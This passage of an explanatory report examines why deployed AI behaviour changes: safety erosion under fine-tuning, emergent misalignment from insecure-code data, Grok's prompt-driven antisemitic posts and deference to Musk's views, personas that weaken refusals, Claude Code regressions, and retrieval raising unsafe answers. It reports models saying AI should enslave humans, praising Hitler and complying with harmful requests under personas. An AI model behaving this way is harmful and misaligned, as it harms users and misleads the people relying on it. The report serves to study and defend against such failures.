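Plaut argues against regularization, the pull toward the starting model that β controls, as the explanation for why safety survived. The pull did favor safety during helpfulness training, because that stage started from the safety-trained model. But the first stage had an equally strong pull toward the original, unsafe model and still changed the model far more than helpfulness training did. Regularization also can't explain why helpfulness disappeared when the order was reversed, because the pull then favored helpfulness. On average, halving β didn't reduce the share of safety that survived, which is further evidence against regularization.

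A more serious worry is that the helpfulness training may have been too weak to erase much of the safety training. It raised helpfulness only slightly in the safety-trained models. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. He also raises the possibility that safety training had already brought the models close to a point where small changes couldn't make them more helpful. The models never learned to be both very safe and very helpful, although the training data included models that were, such as GPT-5.1.

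### Why the results differ

The use of agents can't be the whole reason. In two 2025 studies that Plaut cites, agents lost safety after training without malicious data. Zhan and colleagues trained search agents to be more helpful, and Hahm and colleagues trained models to be better agents. Both studies measured whether the agent refused harmful requests, whereas Plaut measured whether it took care with mostly legitimate ones by checking records and asking questions over several steps. That habit may be harder to undo than a refusal that depends on its first few words.

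The data also differed. In Alpaca, the answers comply with the user's request, so training on them makes a compliant opening more likely. In Plaut's recorded attempts, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated ($R^2 = 0.01$), so favoring the more helpful attempt did little to encourage carelessness. An agent could get full marks on both by looking up the missing information before acting.

Regularization could also explain part of the difference between the studies. It can't explain the difference between the two stages of Plaut's experiment, since both used it, but his argument doesn't apply to a comparison with Alpaca fine-tuning, which used none. When Qi and colleagues added regularization that pulled Llama-2 toward the safe model, it kept nearly all its refusals.

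The starting models also differed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 had broad safety training from their developers and were then fine-tuned on unrelated data. Plaut's models had just learned safety on the same kind of task they then practiced for helpfulness. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A useful next experiment would be to fine-tune Plaut's safety-trained models on the helpful attempts as ordinary example answers. If safety then collapsed, the training method would be the most likely reason.

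### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

The fine-tuning data in those studies was harmless. Betley and colleagues (2025) used data that was bad in one narrow way and found a much wider change in the model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said AI should enslave humans. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, which Tice and colleagues later produced with bad medical and financial advice. Emergent misalignment also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

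A refusal test could miss this. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that such a model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving alarming answers to open-ended questions about power or society.

The natural control is to train on the same kind of programming task with secure code. Costa and Vicente (2026) did this with four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored how well aligned the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

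| Model | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code did far more damage than secure code in every model, so the flaws in the code must cause most of the effect. Qwen3 still lost 11 points after training on secure code, which looks like the ordinary erosion that Qi and colleagues found. The OpenAI models lost none, but Costa and Vicente trained them through a different service and by a different method.

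### A character learned in pretraining

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) offers the leading explanation. It first shows that the effect isn't limited to code. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, but not after training on correct advice. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones.

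The team then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features, each active on a recognizable kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after the bad training and could also change the model's behavior. The most important one responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". The original GPT-4o became misaligned when they increased this feature's activity, and the bad behavior in the misaligned models subsided when they reduced it.

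In this account, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so strengthening that character is an easy way for fine-tuning to fit examples of insecure code. Doing so also strengthens its other traits. Reasoning models trained with rewards for wrong answers sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

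*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training and lets older behavior return. A result from Wang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this. They gave the same bad data to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It started with a few narrow problems but no general misalignment, and ended about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This model had little safety training to erode, although the bad data could have weakened its other assistant training.

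Costa and Vicente think the model also gets worse at playing characters in general. They had models answer a morality questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme answer 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so the change wasn't a broad loss of ability. They also cite Li and colleagues' finding that harmful answers are easier to predict from how close a question is to the training data, which doesn't fit the idea that the model makes a single switch from a good character to a bad one.

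Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the damage varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicts where the damage will appear. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. The persona account explains why the misbehavior spreads so widely, but it doesn't explain as well why the misbehavior appears in some answers and not others.

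### Why the change looks sudden

Emergent misalignment is a break in the sense used for deployed systems. One version of the model gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, and the next gave them about 20% of the time on the same questions. The change stays in the weights until somebody trains the model again. Unlike erosion, which weakens an existing refusal, emergent misalignment adds behavior that the original model never showed.

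Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data suggest how small changes in training can produce a sudden change in behavior. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With health advice, mild misalignment first appeared when 25% of the examples were bad, and with code it took 75%. Below those levels, the misalignment score was zero. But the toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, well below the level at which the tests showed any misbehavior.

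A rough calculation shows why this might happen. Treat the model as a mixture of a good character and a bad one, with odds of a million to one in favor of the good one. Suppose each wrong answer in the training data triples the odds of the bad character and each right answer halves them. If a share $f$ of the answers is wrong, the log of the odds changes on average by

$$f \log 3 - (1 - f)\log 2$$

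per example. This is negative when $f$ is below about 39%, so the bad character fades away. At 50%, its share of the mixture is still below 1% after 45 examples, but reaches about half after 68 and 99% after 91. Real fine-tuning doesn't work this neatly. In particular, the calculation predicts a model that is almost always bad, while GPT-4o misbehaved in about a fifth of its answers. Wang and colleagues also tested only a few mixtures, so the true threshold may be less sharp than their results suggest.

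Most developers wouldn't knowingly train on thousands of insecure programs, but they could do something similar by accident if a supplier delivered a batch of wrong answers or an automatic grader rewarded them. Wang and colleagues found that rewarding o3-mini for bad advice also made it misaligned. Even training on ordinary text written by people made GPT-4o mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after five to ten steps. Bad rewards don't always have the same result, though. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

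### How well post-training holds

Post-trained safety is unreliable because how much of it survives depends heavily on later training. Gemma kept its refusals through training that removed many of Llama-2's, and Plaut's agents kept most of their caution. No one could have predicted these results from the starting refusal rates or from how harmless the new data looked. Safety learned in pretraining held up better in direct comparisons where models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, but those models were very small. People can also remove a model's safeguards deliberately, often at little cost.

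The effect of earlier safety training also depends on the kind of later training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad example answers, earlier safety training made little difference to how misaligned it became. But after reinforcement learning, o3-mini ended up substantially less misaligned if it had been safety-trained first. The team suggests that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers, whereas example answers can teach it behavior it would almost never produce by itself.

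The misalignment caused by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code was easy to reverse. Training on fewer than 150 examples of secure code lowered the model's misalignment score from well over 10% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, a difference that a developer would miss by checking only the open-ended questions.

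## System prompts

Changing a system prompt only requires editing text, without the dataset, computing time and new weights that fine-tuning involves. Yet one added sentence can alter a product's behavior as visibly as a training run. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, malfunctioned publicly twice within two months in 2025, and xAI traced both failures to text added to Grok's instructions.

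### How a prompt acts

A model reads its system prompt afresh with each request, so an edit takes effect for every user at the next request unless the operator releases it in stages. Undoing the edit restores the old behavior just as fast because the weights never changed. Only the answers given under the edited prompt remain, and some of Grok's later appeared in its own web search results.

One set of weights can also run under several prompts at once. The Grok that answers posts on X has its own instructions, which businesses using the model through xAI's API can leave out.

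### South Africa in answers about baseball

X users can get a public reply from Grok by tagging it in a post. On May 14, 2025, it began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with no evidence behind it. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate and got a reply that didn't mention baseball.

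VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's explanation that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's remarks about South Africa stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of them. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted its explanation late on May 15. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the edit circumvented that process.

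xAI named neither the employee nor the words. Grok told users that its prompt said to accept the claim as real and to bring it up even in answer to unrelated questions. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* warns that this is weak evidence, since a model can invent an account of its own instructions. If the account is right, the model followed only part of the instruction. Its reply about the pitcher did change the subject, but it described the claim as highly debated and added that South African courts and officials had dismissed it as imagined. The edit may have had more power over what Grok talked about than over what it presented as true.

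An employee had made a similar edit in February 2025, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found it by asking Grok to show its reasoning, and xAI removed it. Users were also the first to notice the May failure. xAI then promised to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to monitor Grok constantly, and to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

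### Sixteen hours in July

The July break is harder to reconstruct because xAI changed several things within a few days.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok significantly |
| July 6 | The prompt now permits "politically incorrect" claims |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. Pacific | A code update brings back old instructions |
| July 8, morning | xAI notices the bad replies and starts to investigate |
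| July 8, about 3 p.m. | xAI disables the bot, 16 hours after the update |
| July 9 | xAI releases a new model, Grok 4 |
| July 11 | A new prompt tells Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly, and late that night xAI explains the break |
| July 15 | xAI brings back an earlier prompt that permits politically incorrect claims |

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, attacked people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without any prodding. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a July 7 update changed code that prepares the bot's input and unexpectedly included a set of instructions the company had stopped using. To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time and check whether the problem goes away.

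xAI blamed three instructions in Grok's prompt. One included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect a post's tone, context and language in the reply. The third was to answer like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, Grok sometimes set aside its core values to be engaging, and it reinforced any hate speech already in the thread.

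None of these lines is an instruction to be antisemitic. The instruction about tone would do little harm in a polite discussion and a lot in a hateful one, so how badly the bot behaved depended on the rest of the context. If 1% of threads contained extremist posts and the bot echoed them 30% of the time (both figures are invented), only 0.3% of its replies would be extremist. A tester who sent it questions with no thread attached might see none.

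xAI removed the old code, rebuilt that part of the system and published the new prompt. CBS News also quotes a statement of July 9 in which the company said it was blocking hate speech before Grok posted, which sounds like a filter in the scaffold. The public record of prompts was less useful than xAI had promised in May. Willison looked for the line about offending people and found that it wasn't in the history of the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand. Anybody who had watched that history for changes would have seen the edit of July 6 and missed the lines that xAI later blamed.

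Press reports tended to blame the July 6 edit. The timing fits xAI's account better, because the permission added by that edit was in the prompt for more than a day before the code update, while the reported posts date from July 8. The permission could still have made the effect worse, much as several prompt edits combined in Claude Code. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that xAI removed the permission from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, which suggests the company was wary of it, although Grok 4's prompt contained a version that requires good evidence. The ablations could have separated the effects of the two changes, but xAI's explanation gives no rates.

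### Was the model at fault too?

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts* reproduces. As a claim about what changed on July 7, this is plausible. The behavior changed within hours of the code update, and xAI says it could identify the responsible lines by experiment. As a claim about why those lines were so harmful, it goes further than the evidence.

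Suppose adding an instruction to the system prompt multiplies the odds of a hateful reply by 100. A model that would otherwise write one such reply in a million would now write about one in 10,000, while a model that would otherwise write one in a thousand would now write one in 11. The same edit would cause a scandal only for the second model's company, because the two models were trained differently.

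Some evidence suggests that training contributed. Czopek reports that Musk said on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, a tendency that post-training normally shapes. CBS News quotes a statement about updating the model "where training could be improved", which suggests that the model was part of the problem. Two outside experts told Czopek that training probably played a part along with the instructions, and one of them, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, pointed out that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, in which xAI told the people labeling its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology".

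None of this evidence is strong. The experts had no access to xAI's training process, Musk's remark is vague, and labeling instructions about political bias are very different from praise of Hitler. A better test would give the three lines and the same threads to Grok 3, Grok 4 and other companies' models. If only Grok 3 turned hateful, the weakness would be in its weights, but if they all did, xAI would have a good case for its explanation. That explanation mentions no such comparison. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI published its prompts but little about its training data or alignment methods, so outsiders couldn't easily judge from other records.

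### How far a prompt can push

In something close to a controlled experiment, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using system prompts xAI had used at different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May 16 prompt, citing a lack of neutral statistics, but named the left under the July 6 prompt. A version of Grok without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

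By July 11, the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on the government and the economy. But FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Times took this as a sign that Musk is limited in how he can alter Grok.

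If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the totals alone are weak evidence of a push to the right, because 35 coin tosses would give at least 21 heads about 16% of the time. The split by subject and some of the individual answers are more informative. Grok answered on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and on July 11 that this idea was "subjective fluff". However, xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 between those dates. If the reporters ran all the old prompts on one model, the differences in their test come from the prompts, but the changes that users of X saw that week could have come from either the prompt or the model.

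### What a prompt changes inside the network

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how system prompts affect the computation inside a model and concluded that safety instructions barely change it. They tested 17 openly released models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 questions. Each model answered every question without a system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts, which were divided equally among five types.

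A language model processes text in a series of steps, also known as layers. These internal layers are all part of the weights and have nothing to do with the layers of a deployed system. At each one, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Put the activations for one question in a table $X$, with a row for each token, and make a second table $Y$ for the same question after a system prompt. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how similar the two tables are. After subtracting each column's average, it is

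$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \; \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the tokens have the same relations to one another in both tables, even if a rotation or a change of scale separates the tables, and 0 if the tables have nothing in common.

Usama and Chang counted an internal layer as altered if its average score fell below 0.95. When they compared activations under identical prompts, the score averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. The threshold is about 16 standard deviations below that average (the paper gives about 300, but its own figures work out to 16), so ordinary variation can't explain a result below it. The models ranked in nearly the same order at thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99. The table shows averages for the 14 smaller models.

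| Type of prompt | Example | Internal layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Be a Shakespearean actor and answer in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
| Format | Answer only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Field of expertise | Be a doctor specializing in cardiology | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence, hacking or illegal activities | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

The difference between safety and minimal prompts was small enough to be due to chance. Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since the safety prompts averaged 15 tokens and the persona prompts 14. Large models showed the same gap between persona and safety prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, persona prompts altered 81.5% of internal layers and safety prompts altered 9.1%.

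The safety instructions were still detectable in the models' activations. In the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could identify the type of prompt from these activations 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that models process safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and they give this as the reason attackers so often get past safety rules in prompts.

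The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. The 100 questions covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking is almost irrelevant to ordinary questions like these, whereas an instruction to speak in iambic pentameter applies to every sentence. A safety prompt that worked perfectly should leave ordinary answers unchanged, so the low figure could be a good sign.

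CKA is also poorly suited to measuring refusal. Arditi and colleagues, whom Usama and Chang cite, found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. If a safety prompt pushed every token by the same amount along that direction, subtracting the column averages would remove the push entirely, and the score would stay at exactly 1. The same problem affects another of the paper's main results, that "You have no restrictions" and the instructions to refuse produced almost identical patterns across the internal layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang prove that the drop in CKA depends mainly on the square of the change, so two prompts could push the model equally toward and away from refusal and still lower the score about equally.

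The checks on actual behavior didn't test refusal either. Models whose internal layers changed more also gave more varied answers under different prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.76, but Usama and Chang measured variety by overlap in wording. In another check, they replaced the activations in the most altered internal layers with those from the run without a prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than replacing activations in the least altered layers did, but the check used ten programming tasks and measured only how much of the answer looked like code.

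The results show that, on ordinary questions, an instruction about character or style changes far more of a model's processing than a rule about harm does. The lines xAI blamed in July were instructions about character or style, since they described how Grok should sound.

### The same request under 15 personas

*Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) tested whether 15 one-sentence personas affected refusal in three small open models. Five were suspicious roles, such as an edgy hacker who finds rules boring. Five were respectable roles, such as a pediatrician or a librarian, and five were personality types, such as an extremely agreeable person. (Cao calls all of these traits, but this report uses "trait" to mean a measured tendency.) None of the personas told the model to ignore its rules. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

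Cao used two measures. The first is the average change in the refusal rate, ignoring its direction:

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau \in T} |R_\tau - R_0|$$

where $R_\tau$ is the refusal rate under persona $\tau$, $R_0$ is the rate with no persona, and $T$ is the set of personas. The second is the share of individual decisions that flip. The two can differ a lot. If a persona makes the model refuse ten requests it used to accept and accept ten it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same but 20 decisions have flipped.

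The table covers 12 of the personas on four sets of harmful requests. Its last two columns show the same measures after Cao's proposed remedy.

| Model | Refusal with no persona | Average change | Decisions flipped | Average change after remedy | Flipped after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.4% | 6.4 points | 12.4% | 2.6 points | 5.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 93.9% | 4.5 points | 9.1% | 0.9 points | 4.0% |
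| Gemma 4 E2B | 77.0% | 12.7 points | 18.1% | 2.2 points | 4.7% |

Some effects are much larger than the averages. With no persona, Gemma refused 99 of 100 plainly malicious requests. Adding a persona changed its refusal rate by 13.7 points on average, and nearly all of that change was extra compliance, since a 99% refusal rate can hardly rise. Its average harmful-compliance rate rose from 1% to about 14%, even though two-thirds of the personas were respectable roles or personality types.

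Personas also made the models refuse some harmless requests they would otherwise have answered, and answer some they would otherwise have refused. Adding a persona changed between 11% and 21% of decisions on harmless requests that look suspicious or come close to a sensitive subject. An operator who gives a customer-service bot a cheerful character could make it more or less safe, even if the system prompt doesn't mention safety.

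The results also bear on xAI's claim of independence. The same 12 sentences changed Gemma's refusal rate almost three times as much as Qwen's, so the damage a prompt does depends on the model's weights. However, both models are much smaller than Grok, and the personas are milder than what xAI's bot processed on X.

### Training a model to refuse in any role

Cao's remedy is to train the model to keep its refusals the same whatever persona the operator assigns. The method is a form of self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model receives a request without a persona, the copy being trained receives the same request with one, and training penalizes differences between the two copies.

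The best version penalizes only part of that difference. Cao first measured how each persona moved the model's activations on harmful requests, at the internal layer that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Most personas moved them toward the harmless side. Four directions accounted for 77% to 79% of the variation among the personas. That is less impressive than it sounds, because so few personas can vary in only a dozen or so directions, but four directions picked at random from those would account for only about a third. The penalty is

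$$\frac{\|(h(x,\tau) - h_0(x))\,U^\top\|^2}{\|h_0(x)\|^2}$$

where $h(x,\tau)$ is the activation for request $x$ with the persona, $h_0(x)$ is the frozen copy's activation without it, and $U$ holds the four directions. The model can change freely in every other direction, which should let it keep the persona's style. Training used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

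The remedy cut the average change in refusal by 60% to 83% and the share of flipped decisions by at least half. For three personas that Cao had kept out of training, the average change fell from 4–7 points to 1.5–3 points. Scores on general ability stayed about the same. In a control run with Llama, Cao used four random directions instead, and the average change fell from 6.4 to 4.6 points, so nearly half the improvement in that model could come from this kind of training in general. With the random directions, the model also refused 22% of harmless requests, compared with 15.5% with the remedy.

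The training target was the model's own behavior with no persona, yet refusal with no persona also rose, from 77% to 92% in Gemma. Cao suggests that the update affects behavior both with and without a persona because both depend on the same weights. That is reasonable, but it means the remedy did more than preserve existing refusals, and it is unclear what else it changed.

Some operators may want to change what a model refuses. A hospital might want an assistant that discusses lethal doses with its doctors, and a school might want a tutor that refuses more than the model does by default. A model trained to ignore personas in its safety decisions would resist both changes, as well as the edgy hacker persona. Developers could train it to accept explicit permissions and ignore character descriptions, but Cao's experiments don't test whether a model can distinguish the two.

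Both studies also sent only single requests. In a long conversation, a 15-token safety rule may sit thousands of tokens before the latest message. The July break suggests that the user's text in between matters, because Grok went wrong partly by following the thread instead of its own values. But its prompt included an instruction to reflect the thread, so the case can't show whether a sound rule becomes less effective as a conversation grows.

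### Easy to change, in both directions

Prompts feature in a large share of the breaks that companies have publicly explained. Examples include Grok's breaks in February, May and July 2025, and the instruction that made Claude Code less wordy but worse at coding. Prompts are a common source of breaks because an edit is easy to make, needs no training run that colleagues might notice, and reaches every user at once. It may also skip the release tests that new weights go through.

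System prompts probably cause a smaller share of sudden behavior changes than public reports suggest. A faulty line in a prompt is much easier to identify than a faulty reward signal, because engineers can delete it and rerun the same questions within minutes. It is also less embarrassing to admit, because the company can still say its model is sound, as xAI did.

The same features make editing the prompt the quickest repair, even for faults that began in another layer. OpenAI edited prompts to reduce flattery and talk of goblins, and xAI did so to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions. The Decoder reported that a fix to Grok 4 itself was still being developed. Even a quick response can take hours. In July 2025, xAI noticed the antisemitic replies in the morning, but the bot stayed online until about 3 p.m.

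A safety trait that depends on the system prompt is easily lost. It disappears when the same weights run under different instructions, just as the political slant of Grok on X disappeared in the business version. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also remove the trait. After Grok's behavior suddenly changed in July, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt. By July 15, it was again using a prompt with that permission, which required no retraining.

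## Memory, retrieval and context handling

A system prompt stays the same until somebody edits it, but the rest of the context changes from one request to the next. A system's behavior can therefore change even when nobody at the company has edited anything, for instance because the scaffold saved a new note about a user or somebody posted a new web page.

### From storage to context

Text goes through several steps before it reaches the model. Something first has to decide what to save. A chatbot might condense months of conversation into a short profile of the user, while an agent might keep a summary of how it completed a task. When a new request arrives, the scaffold selects the notes and documents that seem relevant and adds them to the context, usually with an instruction on how to use them. If the result is too long, it shortens or deletes the older parts. For a user's message $x$,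 the context is then roughly

$$C(x) = \mathrm{trim}\big(i,\ H,\ M(x),\ D(x),\ x\big)$$

where $i$ is the scaffold's instruction, $H$ is the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning, $M(x)$ is the selected notes and $D(x)$ is the retrieved documents.

A trait can change at any of these steps. A profile may record that a user likes encouragement but leave out that they once asked for blunt criticism. Trimming can remove a warning from early in a conversation. Many agents also store the model's output, so one odd answer can influence later ones.

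According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents on a personal computer, puts a set of text files into the context on every turn and by default truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters. A rule could therefore drop out of the context because somebody added text elsewhere in the same file. When a session gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the older content with a summary. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) logged each time this happened, in case it caused a sudden change in behavior unrelated to the settings being tested.

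### Three faults in Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. In its post-mortem, Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate product changes. The API, through which other companies use the same models, was unaffected, so the model weights were not the cause.

| Change | Introduced | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
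| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting, so the company made it the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Anthropic had measured the drop in quality but misjudged how much users would mind it. It tried making the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff. The default is now high again for most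 models and higher still for Opus 4.7.

The second fault came from a change intended to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available on later turns. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, and the whole conversation must then be processed again. The change was meant to make that restart cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. The model kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions available to it. The deletions also made the cache useless, and Anthropic believes this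 is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which few tests would include. Two unrelated experiments also hid it inside the company. One of them, a change to how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

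Anthropic added word limits to the system prompt while preparing for Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing found no problems. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop in Opus 4.6, whose weights hadn't changed, shows that the prompt did harm by itself. Without that result, it would have been easy to blame the new Opus 4.7 weights, which were released on the same day as the limits.

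A 3% loss is hard to detect. If that means three percentage points, and the model solves half the tasks in a test, the test needs about 2,200 tasks under each prompt before the drop is twice its standard error. Using the same tasks under both prompts reduces that number, but a test with 100 tasks would usually miss the drop.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and check the effect of each line. Changes that might make the model less capable would have a longer trial period and reach users gradually.

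All of these problems affected quality. Users saw forgetfulness, strange tool choices and worse code, but Anthropic reports no change in how the models handled harmful requests. This bug deleted only the model's reasoning, but a similar one could affect safety if it deleted, say, a user's instruction to leave certain files alone.

### When Grok 4 searched for itself

Retrieval can also bring a fault from one model into another. A few days after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it gave its surname as Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web when somebody asked for one. The search put a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" into its context. The meme came from antisemitic posts that an older model had written on July 8.

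Grok's other habit was to look up Elon Musk's opinions. According to xAI, when a user asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The Decoder describes a test in which Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched Musk's posts for the relevant words and cited his position in its reasoning. Users saw similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a longer answer with arguments on both sides.

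xAI had asked Grok 4 to use sources representing all sides of a controversial subject, and nothing in the system prompt instructed it to consult Musk. Willison's explanation is that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his views to guide its answers. If so, the search tool supplied the text, but the model's weights led it to search for Musk's views.

xAI made the first repair in the prompt. It told Grok that its answers must come from independent analysis and not from earlier statements by Grok, Musk or xAI. It also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them, and later added the words "even when asked". These lines deal with the two habits that users had noticed. They do little about the general weakness, which is that the model may accept a web page's description of what it is like.

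### Safe documents, unsafe answers

Companies often add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to make a model more reliable, since it can then base its answers on documents they trust. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether RAG also makes answers safer. The study put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without documents from English Wikipedia. For each question, a standard search method picked the five best-matching paragraphs out of about 20 million, and the models were told to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

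Eight of the 11 models gave clearly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it became vulnerable in all 16 risk categories, up from seven. Only 5.3% of the sets of five Wikipedia paragraphs included anything that answered the harmful question, so dangerous information in Wikipedia doesn't seem to explain the increase.

| Model | Unsafe with no documents | Unsafe with safe documents | Unsafe with a harmful document |
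|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
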